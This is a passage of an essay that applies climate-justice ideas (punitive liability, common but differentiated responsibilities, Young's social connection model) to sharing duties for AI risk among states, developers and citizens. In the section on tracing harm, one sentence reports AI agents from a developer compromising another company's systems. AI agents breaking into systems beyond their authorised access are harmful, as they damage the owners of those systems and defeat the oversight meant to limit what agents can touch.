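Ordinary liability gives even the unlucky company too little reason to be careful, because a company cannot pay more than it has. At $10 million a life, OpenAI's $130 billion would compensate the families of 13,000 people. If a disaster killed 13 million, OpenAI would lose no more money than if it killed 13,000.

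The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging for the larger danger when a smaller accident reveals it. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for a court to collect the damages. When a company's AI causes a lesser harm that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company had taken. In a simplified version:

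extra damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ probability of the smaller accident

Suppose that releasing a system creates a 1 in 100 million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That is 80 expected deaths, or $800 million at $10 million per death. If the release also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same flaw, the company would owe $8 billion in extra damages after such an accident. Its expected extra damages would be $800 million, which equals the expected harm from the possible extinction.

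The extra damages would be $800 billion if the chance of extinction were 1 in a million, and $800 trillion, more than any company could pay, if it were 1 in 1,000. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them before release. But no insurer could cover the largest figures either. His proposal therefore suits small chances of catastrophe better than the probabilities that some AI researchers give. If a developer is taking a 1 in 1,000 risk with everyone's life, the better remedy is to stop the release.

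Other difficulties are practical. The court would have to estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened, with less evidence than the judges in Hamm had about one lake. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual injury. Weil accepts that the law would have to change. The approach would also fail if a catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, or if companies hid their near misses.

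In the Hamm case, Lliuya asked for money before any flood and lost because a 1% chance of one over 30 years was too small. A claim brought before an AI catastrophe could fail for the same reason, though many people who fear such a catastrophe would regard a 1% chance as intolerable. The judges said that the probability a claimant must show depends on how severe the damage would be, so a court that followed them could demand much less than 5% when millions of lives were threatened. But German property law protects owners from specific threats to what they own, and a court would have to extend it a long way to cover a general danger to everyone.

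### Where AI is easier to trace

Some harms from AI are easier to trace than the melting of a glacier, which can't be linked to particular emitters by examining the ice. An AI model has a developer, a name and usually a release date, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can record what it does. After OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face earlier this year, it was possible to identify whose agents they were without the large sets of simulations used in climate research. A court could treat causation in an accident or attack of this kind much as it would in a case about a faulty car.

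Foresight is also easier to prove for AI. The judges in Hamm had to reconstruct what a coal company should have learned from scientific papers in the 1950s and 1960s. Leaders of frontier AI developers have publicly warned of catastrophe while building the systems they warned about, so they could hardly claim ignorance. The dispute over start dates also largely disappears, because these companies have built such systems for only a few years.

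Harm is harder to trace once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer has no record of how copies are used on private machines. An investigator might identify the original model but not the person who changed it, and would have to decide how much of the harm came from the release and how much from the changes.

Tracing harm is harder still when it comes from millions of ordinary uses. Suppose that wages for translators fall by a third over ten years. An economist could borrow the climate scientists' method and estimate what wages would have been without OpenAI. But many of the translators' clients would have used Claude or Gemini instead, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on how quickly rivals would have replaced OpenAI. Callahan and Mankin could ignore whether other producers would have replaced Chevron because they were measuring the effects of gas that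 Chevron's products had actually put into the air. OpenAI's part in the fall in wages leaves no comparable physical trace.

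## How should duties be divided among unequal contributors?

In 1992, governments agreed to divide the work of addressing climate change without waiting for exact attribution. They adopted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), which holds that all states share a duty to protect the climate, but what each owes depends on how much it has contributed to the problem and how much it can do about it. Governments have argued about the principle's meaning ever since. Campaigners and research institutes now want to apply it, or something like it, to AI.

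### From Rio to Paris

The first statement of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text from 1992. Principle 7 gives two reasons why developed countries bear a special responsibility: their contribution, through the pressure their societies put on the global environment, and their capability, through "the technologies and financial resources they command". *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) compares Principle 7 with the treaties that followed.

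States negotiated the UN climate convention at the same time, but worded it more carefully because it would bind them. Under Article 3(1), countries should protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead. The article does not mention that these countries contributed more to the damage. American negotiators wanted even weaker wording, so that the principle would only guide states and could not apply outside the convention. No climate treaty has listed the criteria for a country's fair share, as Galvao Ferreira observes in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*.

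The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle by setting binding emissions targets for a list of developed countries and none for all others. The list roughly matched the membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but countries had put themselves on it without a formal test. China had no target. According to *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), American politicians feared that their own industry would suffer while China burned coal freely, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

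The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not list which countries count as developed. It keeps the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) but adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances". The addition suited both sides because China and India could say it changed nothing, while the United States could say that a country's category would now change as it grew richer. Each country sets its own target and explains why it considers the target fair. Governments review their collective progress every five years, but nobody officially judges whether any one country has done enough.

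### Contribution, ability to pay and benefit

A state might owe more because it caused more of the problem, because it can better afford to help, or because it gained more from the activity that caused the harm. Shue (1999), in *Global environment and international inequality*, argues that people need not choose between rival theories of justice to see who should pay. He starts from three principles that most people already accept:

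- Someone who imposes costs on others without their consent should carry extra burdens until the resulting inequality is corrected.
- When everyone has to contribute to a shared effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most.
- When there is enough for everyone to have a decent minimum, it is unfair to leave some people below it.

Shue concludes that all three principles require rich industrial states to pay for protecting the environment. The argument is attractive because it needs few philosophical assumptions, but it depends on the fact that, in the climate case, the states that polluted most also became the richest. It also does more to establish who should pay than how much each should pay.

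One objection to charging polluters is that poor countries also benefited from industrialisation, through medicines and machines. Shue replies that they generally had to pay for what they received. A second objection is that many of the polluters are dead. Shue answers that people now living in rich countries still enjoy the wealth the pollution helped create, so they cannot treat it as unconnected to them. This reply relies on who benefited from the pollution as well as who contributed to it.

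Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, thinks the principle that polluters should pay has considerable appeal but is incomplete. Polluters who have died cannot pay, and charging their descendants would make people pay for pollution they did not cause. He also doubts that the remaining duties can be assigned to those who benefited from industrialisation. Without the industrial revolution, different people would have met and had children, so hardly anyone alive today would exist, which makes it hard to say that industrialisation left them better off than they would otherwise have been. The difficulty is real, but this reasoning may rule out too many duties. Someone who inherits a stolen painting should return it even if their parents met because of the theft.

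In later work, Caney (2009) combines contribution with ability to pay. Polluters pay for the harm they are responsible for, unless paying would push them into poverty, and wealthy people cover what remains, especially if their wealth came from unjust or dangerous activity. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that this view does not distinguish emissions that are easy to avoid from those that are hard to avoid, and that it requires very little of poor people even when they caused the harm. The second objection is more serious for AI, because a small, poor group could in principle release a very dangerous model, and the poverty that might excuse it from paying compensation would hardly justify the release.

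### Ignorance and necessity

For much of the industrial age, people who burned coal could not reasonably have known that doing so would change the climate. Philosophers call this the excusable ignorance objection to making polluters pay. Many say the excuse ended around 1990, when the UN's panel of climate scientists published its first assessment.

Shue argues that making people pay for damage differs from punishing them for it. It would be unfair to punish a homeowner whose tree roots cracked a neighbour's drain if nobody could have seen the roots, but it may still be fair to ask the homeowner to pay for the repair. Caney gives more weight to ignorance as an excuse because two centuries of emissions would cost far more to make good than a drain, and this is one reason he turns to ability to pay for the earliest emissions. Their disagreement concerns only emissions made before the harm was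 widely known, and more than half of all fossil carbon dioxide has entered the air since 1990.

Shue also distinguishes subsistence emissions from luxury emissions. Methane from a rice field that feeds a family is not morally equivalent to carbon dioxide from a Sunday drive, even if both warm the planet equally. He thinks it unfair to ask some people to give up necessities so that others can keep their luxuries. He does not think this entitles poor countries to pollute as they like. In an essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015), he criticises both rich countries that deny their historical responsibility and countries that claim a right to develop however they please. He regards both as trying to keep the benefits of growth at home while everyone else shares the burdens.

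In *After You*, Shue also asks whether rich countries may refuse to act until poor ones do. His principles give them little excuse for waiting, since they caused more of the problem and can cut emissions without endangering anyone's subsistence. This argument is much weaker when two wealthy rivals are each waiting for the other, as AI developers and their governments often are.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

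On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but other courts take them seriously. The judges held that CBDR requires burdens to be divided equitably, taking account of "historical and current contributions" to emissions as well as countries' present capabilities and circumstances. Rajamani considers this a significant advance, because rich countries had worked for decades to keep historical responsibility out of the treaties. According to figures cited in the opinion, developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4%.

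The judges also replaced the two old categories with a spectrum. States that have progressed considerably since 1992 fall between the developed and the least developed countries, and some of them now emit a great deal and can do more. Judge Xue objected that this middle group, which she put at 110 countries, has no basis in the treaties and no clear criteria for membership. Rajamani replies that the older categories never had clear criteria either.

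The judges gave contribution less weight elsewhere in the opinion. States have a duty under customary law to take care not to cause significant environmental harm, and the judges said more capable states must meet a more demanding standard. They did not say whether a state that had emitted more must also take more care. They also said the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities creates no new obligations but helps courts interpret existing ones.

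The International Court of Justice's climate advisory opinion rejects the argument that no state can be held responsible because all states' emissions mix together. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (2026), the judges found that scientists can determine each state's total contribution, past and present, and that the involvement of many wrongdoers "creates no legal impediment" to holding one of them responsible. They cited the court's earlier judgment on the war in the Congo, which allowed courts to allocate parts of an injury among the actors who had combined to cause it. A claimant must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between a state's wrongful conduct and the damage. The article argues that the judges accepted apportionment in principle but left others to find a method.

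Verfassungsblog's *Cooperation Without Justice?* (2025) criticizes the opinion for calling on developed countries to do more without specifying how much more, an amount that depends heavily on the method chosen. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and emits 13% of its fossil carbon dioxide. The world can emit another 150 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Dividing that budget equally among people would give the United States about 6 billion tonnes, little more than a year of its current emissions, while dividing it in proportion to current emissions would give it nearly 20 billion tonnes, or about four years' worth.

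Rajamani, who advised Vanuatu in the case, thinks the opinion strengthens the law but expects it to have limited effect within the UN climate talks, because the Paris Agreement still lets each country judge whether its own contribution is fair. National courts have more freedom to use the opinion, and some have begun to.

### Dividing 100 units of safety cost

Suppose that making AI safer costs 100 units, for safety research, inspectors and better security, and three states must share the bill. One is home to most frontier developers, another is rich but mainly uses AI that others build, and the third is poor and has little access to AI. The table gives each state's payment, followed by the invented figure that determines it.

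| Ground | Developer state | Rich user state | Poor state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (share of risk created) | 90 (90%) | 10 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Ability to pay (income left after basic needs) | 60 ($15 trillion) | 36 ($9 trillion) | 4 ($1 trillion) |
| Benefit (yearly gain from AI) | 50 ($500 billion) | 45 ($450 billion) | 5 ($50 billion) |
| Average of the three | 66.7 | 30.3 | 3 |

The developer state pays most on every ground, so Shue's convergence holds to that extent. But the choice of ground matters to the rich user state, which pays 10 units if duties follow contribution and 45 if they follow benefit. It would probably argue that whoever builds dangerous systems should pay to make them safe, and the developer state would reply that its customers want the benefits without sharing that cost.

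The poor state never pays more than 5 units, and Shue's guarantee of a decent minimum might exempt it altogether. The other two states would then owe 62.5 and 37.5 units if they divided the cost by ability to pay.

A state's contribution also depends on the kind of risk. The 90% in the table is a share of frontier system development. For risks that come from widespread use, such as job loss, contribution depends more on how much automation a state's firms carry out. If firms in the rich user state carried out 45% of that automation, the state would owe 45 units on grounds of contribution instead of 10.

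Contribution would also be the hardest basis to measure, since AI has no common unit like the tonne of emissions. Treasuries already estimate national income, and economists can at least try to estimate the gains from AI. Negotiators may therefore find it easiest to set exact amounts by ability to pay. They can still take rough account of contribution, because they know which states host frontier developers.

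### Should companies bear the duty instead?

CBDR divides duties among states. This makes sense for emissions that come from millions of homes, farms and factories, since only a government can act for all of them. In AI, a few companies do most of the dangerous work and have much of the money. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development agency, estimates that companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021. American government agencies outside the Department of Defense spent $1.5 billion, and the European Commission $1.1 billion.

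If the developer state in the example paid its 90 units out of general taxation, its nurses and bus drivers would be subsidising its AI companies. Charging the companies would be fairer and give them a reason to reduce the risk. But the duties cannot fall on companies alone, because no company can compel its rivals to take the same precautions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that developers and the bodies that govern them, the two groups its experts held most responsible, could become lax together. A developer that takes precautions is at a disadvantage, so it is tempted to press for looser rules, which then put other cautious developers at an even greater disadvantage. A company therefore still has a duty to make its systems safe when its government is lax, and a government still has a duty to regulate when companies promise to regulate themselves.

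The American think tank SCSP has proposed an international AI body funded mostly by states, in proportion to their votes, and partly by companies, in proportion to their market value. SCSP wants to keep the companies' share small to prevent them from capturing the body. Market value is a reasonable guide to who can pay, but a valuable chip-maker would owe more than a reckless developer with little money. A fee for each frontier training run would better reflect contribution to risk, though it would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

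### Can AI developers use the excuses that emitters use?

Historical contribution matters less for AI than for climate change because the industry is so young. If a developer's use of computing power tripled every year, the latest year would account for about two-thirds of everything it had ever used. This year's fossil emissions are about 2% of the total since industrialisation. A state whose companies joined the AI frontier a year ago could therefore already have a historical contribution more than half as large as that of a state whose companies had been there from the start.

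Past contributions to AI risk also fade, unlike carbon dioxide. A model from 2020 that nobody uses adds nothing to today's risk. Published weights and ideas are exceptions. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every frontier developer has built on it. Google could reasonably say that it didn't foresee the race that followed.

A different historical argument concerns exploitation more than danger. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN, the Global Digital Justice Forum asks governments to recognise CBDR as a "ground norm" for AI, arguing that the digital economy has long taken data, labour and knowledge from poorer countries without fair return. If this is right, rich countries may owe redress even if AI turns out to be safe. But the argument does not show how to divide the cost of preventing a catastrophe.

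Developers that publicly warned of catastrophe cannot plead ignorance, but it is harder to judge a developer that heard the warnings and rejected them. Perlo recalls that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called claims of an existential threat "complete B.S." Such doubt may be sincere, but it differs from the ignorance of a Victorian mill owner, who had no warning to reject. Holding only the developers that issued warnings liable would also give companies a strong reason to keep quiet about danger.

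Uncertainty about the risk does not by itself excuse inaction. Under the climate convention, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone precautions against serious harm. Whether a similar rule obliges states to regulate AI is unsettled. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds fairly strong support for a precautionary principle in international law but notes that its exact meaning is unclear, including whether it requires action or merely justifies it.

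Ignorance is a better excuse for harms that nobody predicted, such as an unexpected effect of chatbots on how children learn to write. On Shue's view, the developers might then have to help pay for the remedy even though they wouldn't deserve punishment.

Training frontier AI models is rarely comparable to producing the emissions people need to survive. A company may need a better model to stay in business, but if it fails, its staff can find other work. Governments have a stronger case when they say they need advanced AI to defend their people, but that need depends on what their rivals do, so a verified agreement with those rivals could remove it.

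Medical uses are harder to dismiss, because a patient with an incurable cancer has a vital interest in faster research. But the patient needs a treatment however it is found, and a specialised model might find one with less danger. Using AI can be closer to a subsistence need than building it is. A clinic with no doctor may depend on a model to read its X-rays, and it would be unfair to make that clinic pay as much per query as an advertising agency does.

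Poor people often burn coal because they have no affordable alternative. Shue's work on energy suggests that rich countries could also make those emissions unnecessary by supplying one. Similarly, a country that wants its own frontier model to avoid depending on foreigners would have less reason to train one if it had secure access to an existing model.

### Where would China fit?

China shows why a list of developed and developing countries would work badly for AI. Its income per person is about a sixth of America's, and it still negotiates alongside developing countries, as when Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 (2026) "and China" at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. But Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models. In a joint statement reported in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), civil-society groups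 from poorer countries complain that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) as a precedent and recommends sharing duties according to each country's development, technological capacity and ability to govern. The organisation is based in China, though the project's leaders include a Cambridge academic. Under these criteria, China's average income suggests a lighter burden, but its technology suggests a heavy one. The report also calls for leading developers, which would include China's, to be responsible for assessing frontier risks.

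It is probably best to decide a country's position separately for each duty. China could owe less than the United States to a fund whose contributions depend on income per person, and still have to inspect its frontier developers just as strictly. The International Court of Justice's spectrum allows this because a state's position on it depends on its current circumstances rather than its classification under the 1992 climate convention.

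Kyoto's failure also gives a practical reason to treat the United States and China alike on safety. American politicians would not accept limits on emissions while China had none, and they are even less likely to accept limits that China does not share on a technology with military uses. Perlo acknowledges that national security makes the dispute over AI harsher than the one over emissions. But he notes that only a few countries control advanced AI, and he doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever matter as much to advanced AI as they do to emissions. An agreement on frontier AI could therefore begin with far fewer countries than a climate treaty needs.

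### Tiers based on what developers do

Existing law gives some developers heavier duties than others, mostly without referring to countries. Under the European Union's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though openly released models are exempt from some of these duties. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer may contest this classification, and the European Commission may extend it to a model below the threshold on other grounds, including how many people use it.

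These duties apply to a model on the European market whether its developer is American, Chinese or French. They vary with how dangerous a developer's own product is likely to be, which applies the contribution ground to companies. The threshold needs regular revision because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, adds ability to pay as a criterion. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue threshold spares small companies duties they might not be able to meet, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from some precautions. Revenue is therefore a poor basis for deciding who must test for catastrophic risks, though it is a sensible basis for setting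 a fee.

Proposals for international rules use similar tiers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes national regulation based on computing power, with risk assessments and advance approval for frontier systems, and an international agency to monitor that regulation. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes no internationally coordinated rules for low-risk AI, licensing and common safety standards for higher-risk AI, and still tighter restrictions above that. Under either proposal, a country with no frontier developers would have few duties at first and more if its companies reached the frontier, without anyone having to decide whether it was "developing".

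### Limiting risk and sharing benefits

Most people who invoke CBDR for AI are not mainly asking who should prevent a catastrophe. Ray (2021), in *Common but Different Futures*, a report for India's Observer Research Foundation, recommends that developing countries explore the principle for AI's climate impact, such as the emissions from data centres. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, argues in its *Input for the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2026) that CBDR should be the "backbone of AI governance". Its argument likewise begins with energy, water and electronic waste, and it proposes that rich countries and large technology companies finance cleaner infrastructure in poorer countries.

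Other proposals concern access to AI. According to the World Internet Conference, a graphics processor can cost 10 to 30 times as much in African countries as in developed ones, relative to average income. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants public money for a "CERN for AI", a network of research centres named after the European physics laboratory that many countries share. UNCTAD also suggests a shared facility, as well as a hub modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network to help countries acquire AI technology and skills. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) adds that access means little unless countries can also test and use AI systems.

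Governments appear to share this emphasis. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) lists the gap between countries and the need for skills and infrastructure among the dialogue's recurring themes. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that India and many poorer countries judge AI governance largely by who gets access to frontier models, while the major powers are starting to agree on the most catastrophic risks.

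In climate policy, one payment can often both help a poorer country and reduce risk. A rich country that pays for a solar farm in Kenya gives Kenyans electricity and reduces the need for coal. Access to AI does not reduce risk in the same way. A developer that publishes its model's weights may help a criminal gang as much as a Kenyan start-up. A shared facility that runs tested models on its own servers could provide many of the benefits with less danger, although its users would depend on whoever controlled it.

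Access could still be part of a bargain over safety. Under Belfield's proposal for a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without certified regulation of frontier AI could not import advanced chips. This would give many governments a reason to regulate, but the burden would fall hardest on poor states that have created almost none of the risk and have few officials to spare. Under an arrangement closer to CBDR, richer states would pay for poor states' regulators, and a state would need a full inspection system only if somebody planned to train a frontier model there.

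Poor states may also have a claim to influence over AI governance, even if they pay nothing. UNCTAD reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven major international AI initiatives, yet their citizens would be as exposed to a catastrophe as anyone else. The World Internet Conference recommends that affected parties have the right to supervise how leading developers manage frontier risks. This would give those countries some protection that funding for data centres would not. Sharing the benefits of AI also doesn't remove the duty to take precautions, so a company that lets every hospital in Kenya use its model for free still owes Kenyans the precautions it owes everyone else.

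## Who must act when no institution yet can?

In 1992, the year governments agreed to share the burden of protecting the climate, the philosopher Dale Jamieson warned that people might destroy the global environment, "yet no one will be responsible". In Gardiner's summary of his argument, people's ideas about responsibility developed in thinly populated societies with simple technology. Those ideas suit cases where it is easy to see who harmed whom, and where the two people are close together in space and time. Climate change is not such a case, so Jamieson expected people not to see it as an urgent moral problem.

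### From a stolen bicycle to a changed climate

Kingston, in *Climate Change as a three part ethical problem*, sets out six cases that Jamieson later used to show how the sense of responsibility fades:

1. Jack steals Jill's bicycle.
2. Jack is one of several strangers who, acting independently, each take one part of her bicycle until nothing is left.
3. Jack takes one part from each of many bicycles, including Jill's.
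4. Jack orders a used bicycle from a shop. This sets off a chain of events that ends with Jill, on another continent, losing hers.
5. Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up materials needed to make bicycles, so she can never have one.
6. Jack and many strangers, acting independently, set off events that prevent large numbers of future people in another part of the world from ever having bicycles.

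Cases 2 to 5 each change one feature of the theft, and case 6 combines the changes. Jamieson thinks some people no longer sense a moral problem in case 6, although it is the case most like climate change.

Gardiner replies that case 6 leaves out what makes climate change serious. Going without a bicycle is a small loss, but climate change does people real harm, and some of that harm is already happening nearby. Jack's purpose is also unknown, while rich people emit a great deal for luxuries. Gardiner prefers a story about George and his friends, who set off ever larger fireworks over a river. Burning debris falls on the poorer neighbourhoods on the other side. The friends know this and keep promising to cut back or buy safer fireworks, but they never do.

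Kingston objects that this story makes blame too easy to assign. Fireworks are an amusement, but almost everything people do produces emissions. Many victims of climate change are also large emitters, whereas George's victims set off no fireworks.

George's story fits frontier developers better than it fits motorists. There are only a few such developers, they know one another, and several have warned of the danger while building more capable models. The fit is imperfect because AI may also help cure diseases and a disaster could harm the developers too. A firm that uses AI to replace ten workers is closer to Jack in case 6.

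Kingston also argues that Jamieson conflates three questions: how much people must do in total, how they should divide that work, and what each person should do when others don't do their part. The principles of contribution and ability to pay answer the second question, but they give little guidance on what to do while no institution is dividing the work.

### Duties that return to citizens

Gardiner starts from a traditional idea about why governments have authority. People cannot keep the streets safe on their own, so they delegate the task to institutions that act in their name. If the institutions do it well, people forget that the duty was ever theirs. When an institution then fails, the duty seems strange and extreme. Jamieson takes this strangeness as a sign that people need new moral concepts. Gardiner thinks it may show only how well the old arrangement used to work. He adds that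 people may also see what is right but not want to do it.

Gardiner imagines that every police officer in upstate New York resigns and law and order collapse in Albany. The city, the state and then the federal government should step in. If they all fail, citizens must first try to make these institutions do their job and, if that is hopeless, set up new ones. Citizens must also cooperate with good efforts to restore order, and must not profit from the lawlessness by sending in looters. Gardiner doubts that they would need to patrol Albany themselves with rifles, since uncoordinated volunteers would do the job badly and at great cost.

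In the Albany case, the police force resigned. International AI governance has never had an equivalent institution, so the duty is mostly to create institutions rather than repair them. National governments have power over the developers in their territory, and American voters can press Congress to use it. Kenyan voters can press their own government, but it cannot shut down an American data centre. Gardiner accepts that the duty can extend beyond one country's citizens, though his account does not settle how much each person owes.

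The ban on looting is easier to apply. A developer that releases a system it knows any competent regulator would forbid is taking advantage of the lack of a regulator.

The philosopher Baylor Johnson reaches a similar conclusion in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003). Suppose herders share a pasture and have put too many cows on it. If one herder removes a cow, the others' cows eat the grass it would have eaten, and the pasture is no better off. Johnson concludes that the herder's duty is to work for an agreement that limits everyone's herd rather than to cut back alone.

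Johnson's argument excuses AI developers less than it might seem to. It is strongest when others use up everything that one person leaves. If rivals would replace only part of a developer's work, the developer may have a duty to restrain itself as well as to work for an agreement. Working for an agreement also has to involve some sacrifice, and a herder who calls for limits at every village meeting but then buys more cows has hardly done enough.

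Jamieson later proposed a forward-looking idea of responsibility in *Responsibility and Climate Change* (2015), suggesting that an agent is responsible for a bad state of affairs if it could significantly reduce it "without excessive cost". He observes that public debate has focused on the UN, governments and individuals and neglected companies, which can cut emissions very effectively. In his view, individuals matter mainly for the signals they send. People who cycle in bad conditions, for example, make politicians more likely to support cycling. Jamieson leaves "excessive" undefined, and AI developers would disagree with their critics about what counts as excessive. For example, a company might find it too costly to pause development alone, but it could publish its safety tests without excessive cost.

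This kind of responsibility is more than a duty to rescue, which falls on whoever happens to be able to help. Hormio's *Individual Responsibility and the Structural Harm of Climate Change*, on the Blog of the APA, explains the difference using the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. The engineers who could destroy the asteroid would have done nothing to cause the danger. Everyone who is able to limit climate change, however, has also contributed to it, and the remedy is to change the structures that keep producing it. The companies and governments best placed to control advanced AI are likewise the ones building it and paying for it, so it is unlike an asteroid, even though some people describe it as coming regardless.

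### Young's social connection model

The political theorist Iris Marion Young developed her account of shared responsibility from the example of sweatshops. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner at the bottom of such a chain may truthfully say that paying better wages would ruin the business. Shoppers cannot trace what their purchases do to any particular worker.

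Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a responsibility to make it less unjust. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. It supplements ordinary liability, so thugs who beat workers are still guilty of a crime. But Young writes that if activists get one factory closed, two more are likely to open elsewhere. Similarly, fining one reckless AI developer would leave the competitive pressure on the others in place.

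In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, Young offers four measures of how much each agent should do:

- Power: how far the agent can influence the process.
- Privilege: how much the agent benefits from the process as it is.
- Interest: how much the agent would gain from changing it.
- Collective ability: how easily the agent can act with others, for instance through an existing organisation.

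The table gives one plausible ranking for risks from frontier AI, with 1 as the highest.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments of countries with frontier developers | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Frontier developers | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Their employees | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The public | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Governments rank first for power because they can compel every developer on their territory, while a developer controls only itself. Developers gain the most from the present arrangement, so they rank last for interest in changing it, even though a catastrophe could kill their staff too. Employees share the profits, but they work side by side and can organise quickly, as the 1,300 who signed July's letter did. Members of the public would gain the most from safer AI but have little influence as individuals, less than any of the other groups.

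Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, notes that the measures are vague, as Young conceded, and can conflict. Countries that export fossil fuels have great power over climate change but a financial interest in leaving things as they are. Frontier developers are in much the same position. It would be perverse to let them do less because of that interest. Young's example suggests a better reading, in which interest gives people who suffer an injustice a reason to join the effort. Sweatshop workers should help to organise because they know the factories and have the most to gain, though they often need outside support. On that reading, governments and developers have the greatest responsibility to act on AI risk, and the public's main task is to put pressure on them.

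### Can there be responsibility without blame?

Young wanted to keep this shared responsibility separate from blame. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that this lets people off too easily. Suppose a developer ought to support safety rules this year and does nothing. Next year, under Young's theory, the developer will still only have a duty to act from then on, so it could keep failing forever without deserving blame.

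Young argues that people who do nothing deserve criticism but not blame, partly for a practical reason. Executives and shoppers who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse someone else, and in a structural injustice someone else has always contributed too.

Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, doubt that blame has this effect. Anti-sweatshop campaigners blamed Nike by name, which seems to have made shoppers easier to mobilise. Blaming one agent also doesn't have to excuse the others. If ten people push a boulder onto a car when five would have been enough, all ten can owe the owner money. Barry and Macdonald concede that cooperation among the targeted companies has remained weak, which gives Young's worry some support.

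Beck accepts Nussbaum's objection but keeps most of Young's theory. He distinguishes responsibility for how one treats others directly from responsibility for changing unjust structures, and thinks people can be blamed for failing in either. One of his examples is a very rich person who spends large sums lobbying for a policy that worsens an injustice. Even if the lobbying is legal, it is hard to see why others may criticize this person for it but not blame them.

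Beck's version suits AI better than Young's. Young's case against blame is most convincing when millions of people follow ordinary rules and cannot trace the effects of what they do, as with translators who use a chatbot. A frontier developer, by contrast, employs lawyers and lobbyists and has a good idea of what its choices do. If it works to defeat a rule that it knows would protect people, it deserves blame, even if many others also contribute to the danger.

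### Companies that help to write the law

Young observes that governments set minimum labour standards partly so that harsher employers cannot undercut decent ones. A developer that says competition prevents it from being careful has the same reason to want binding rules. It also has unusual influence over the content of those rules.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not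 precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The court test is the most worrying provision. The government would have to prove its case with evidence that its opponent largely controls. By the time it could show that a catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it. A reasonable argument for the test is that a government that could block models without going to court might punish companies it disliked. But a judge could also guard against such abuse under a less demanding standard, such as whether the risk was substantial.

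Anthropic could also argue that a modest law is better than none. If a strict bill would prevent ten units of harm but has a 20% chance of passing, it prevents two units on average. A bill half as effective with a 60% chance of passing prevents three. But a company with influence in Congress helps determine those chances, so it cannot treat the strict bill's poor prospects as fixed if its own lobbying is one of the causes.

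Jamieson writes that many of the largest fossil fuel producers fund misinformation and press governments to keep policies that favour their products. Anthropic, by contrast, warns the public about its own industry and asks Congress for a law. But like those producers, it is trying to shape the rules that will bind it, and the public saw the text only because somebody leaked it.

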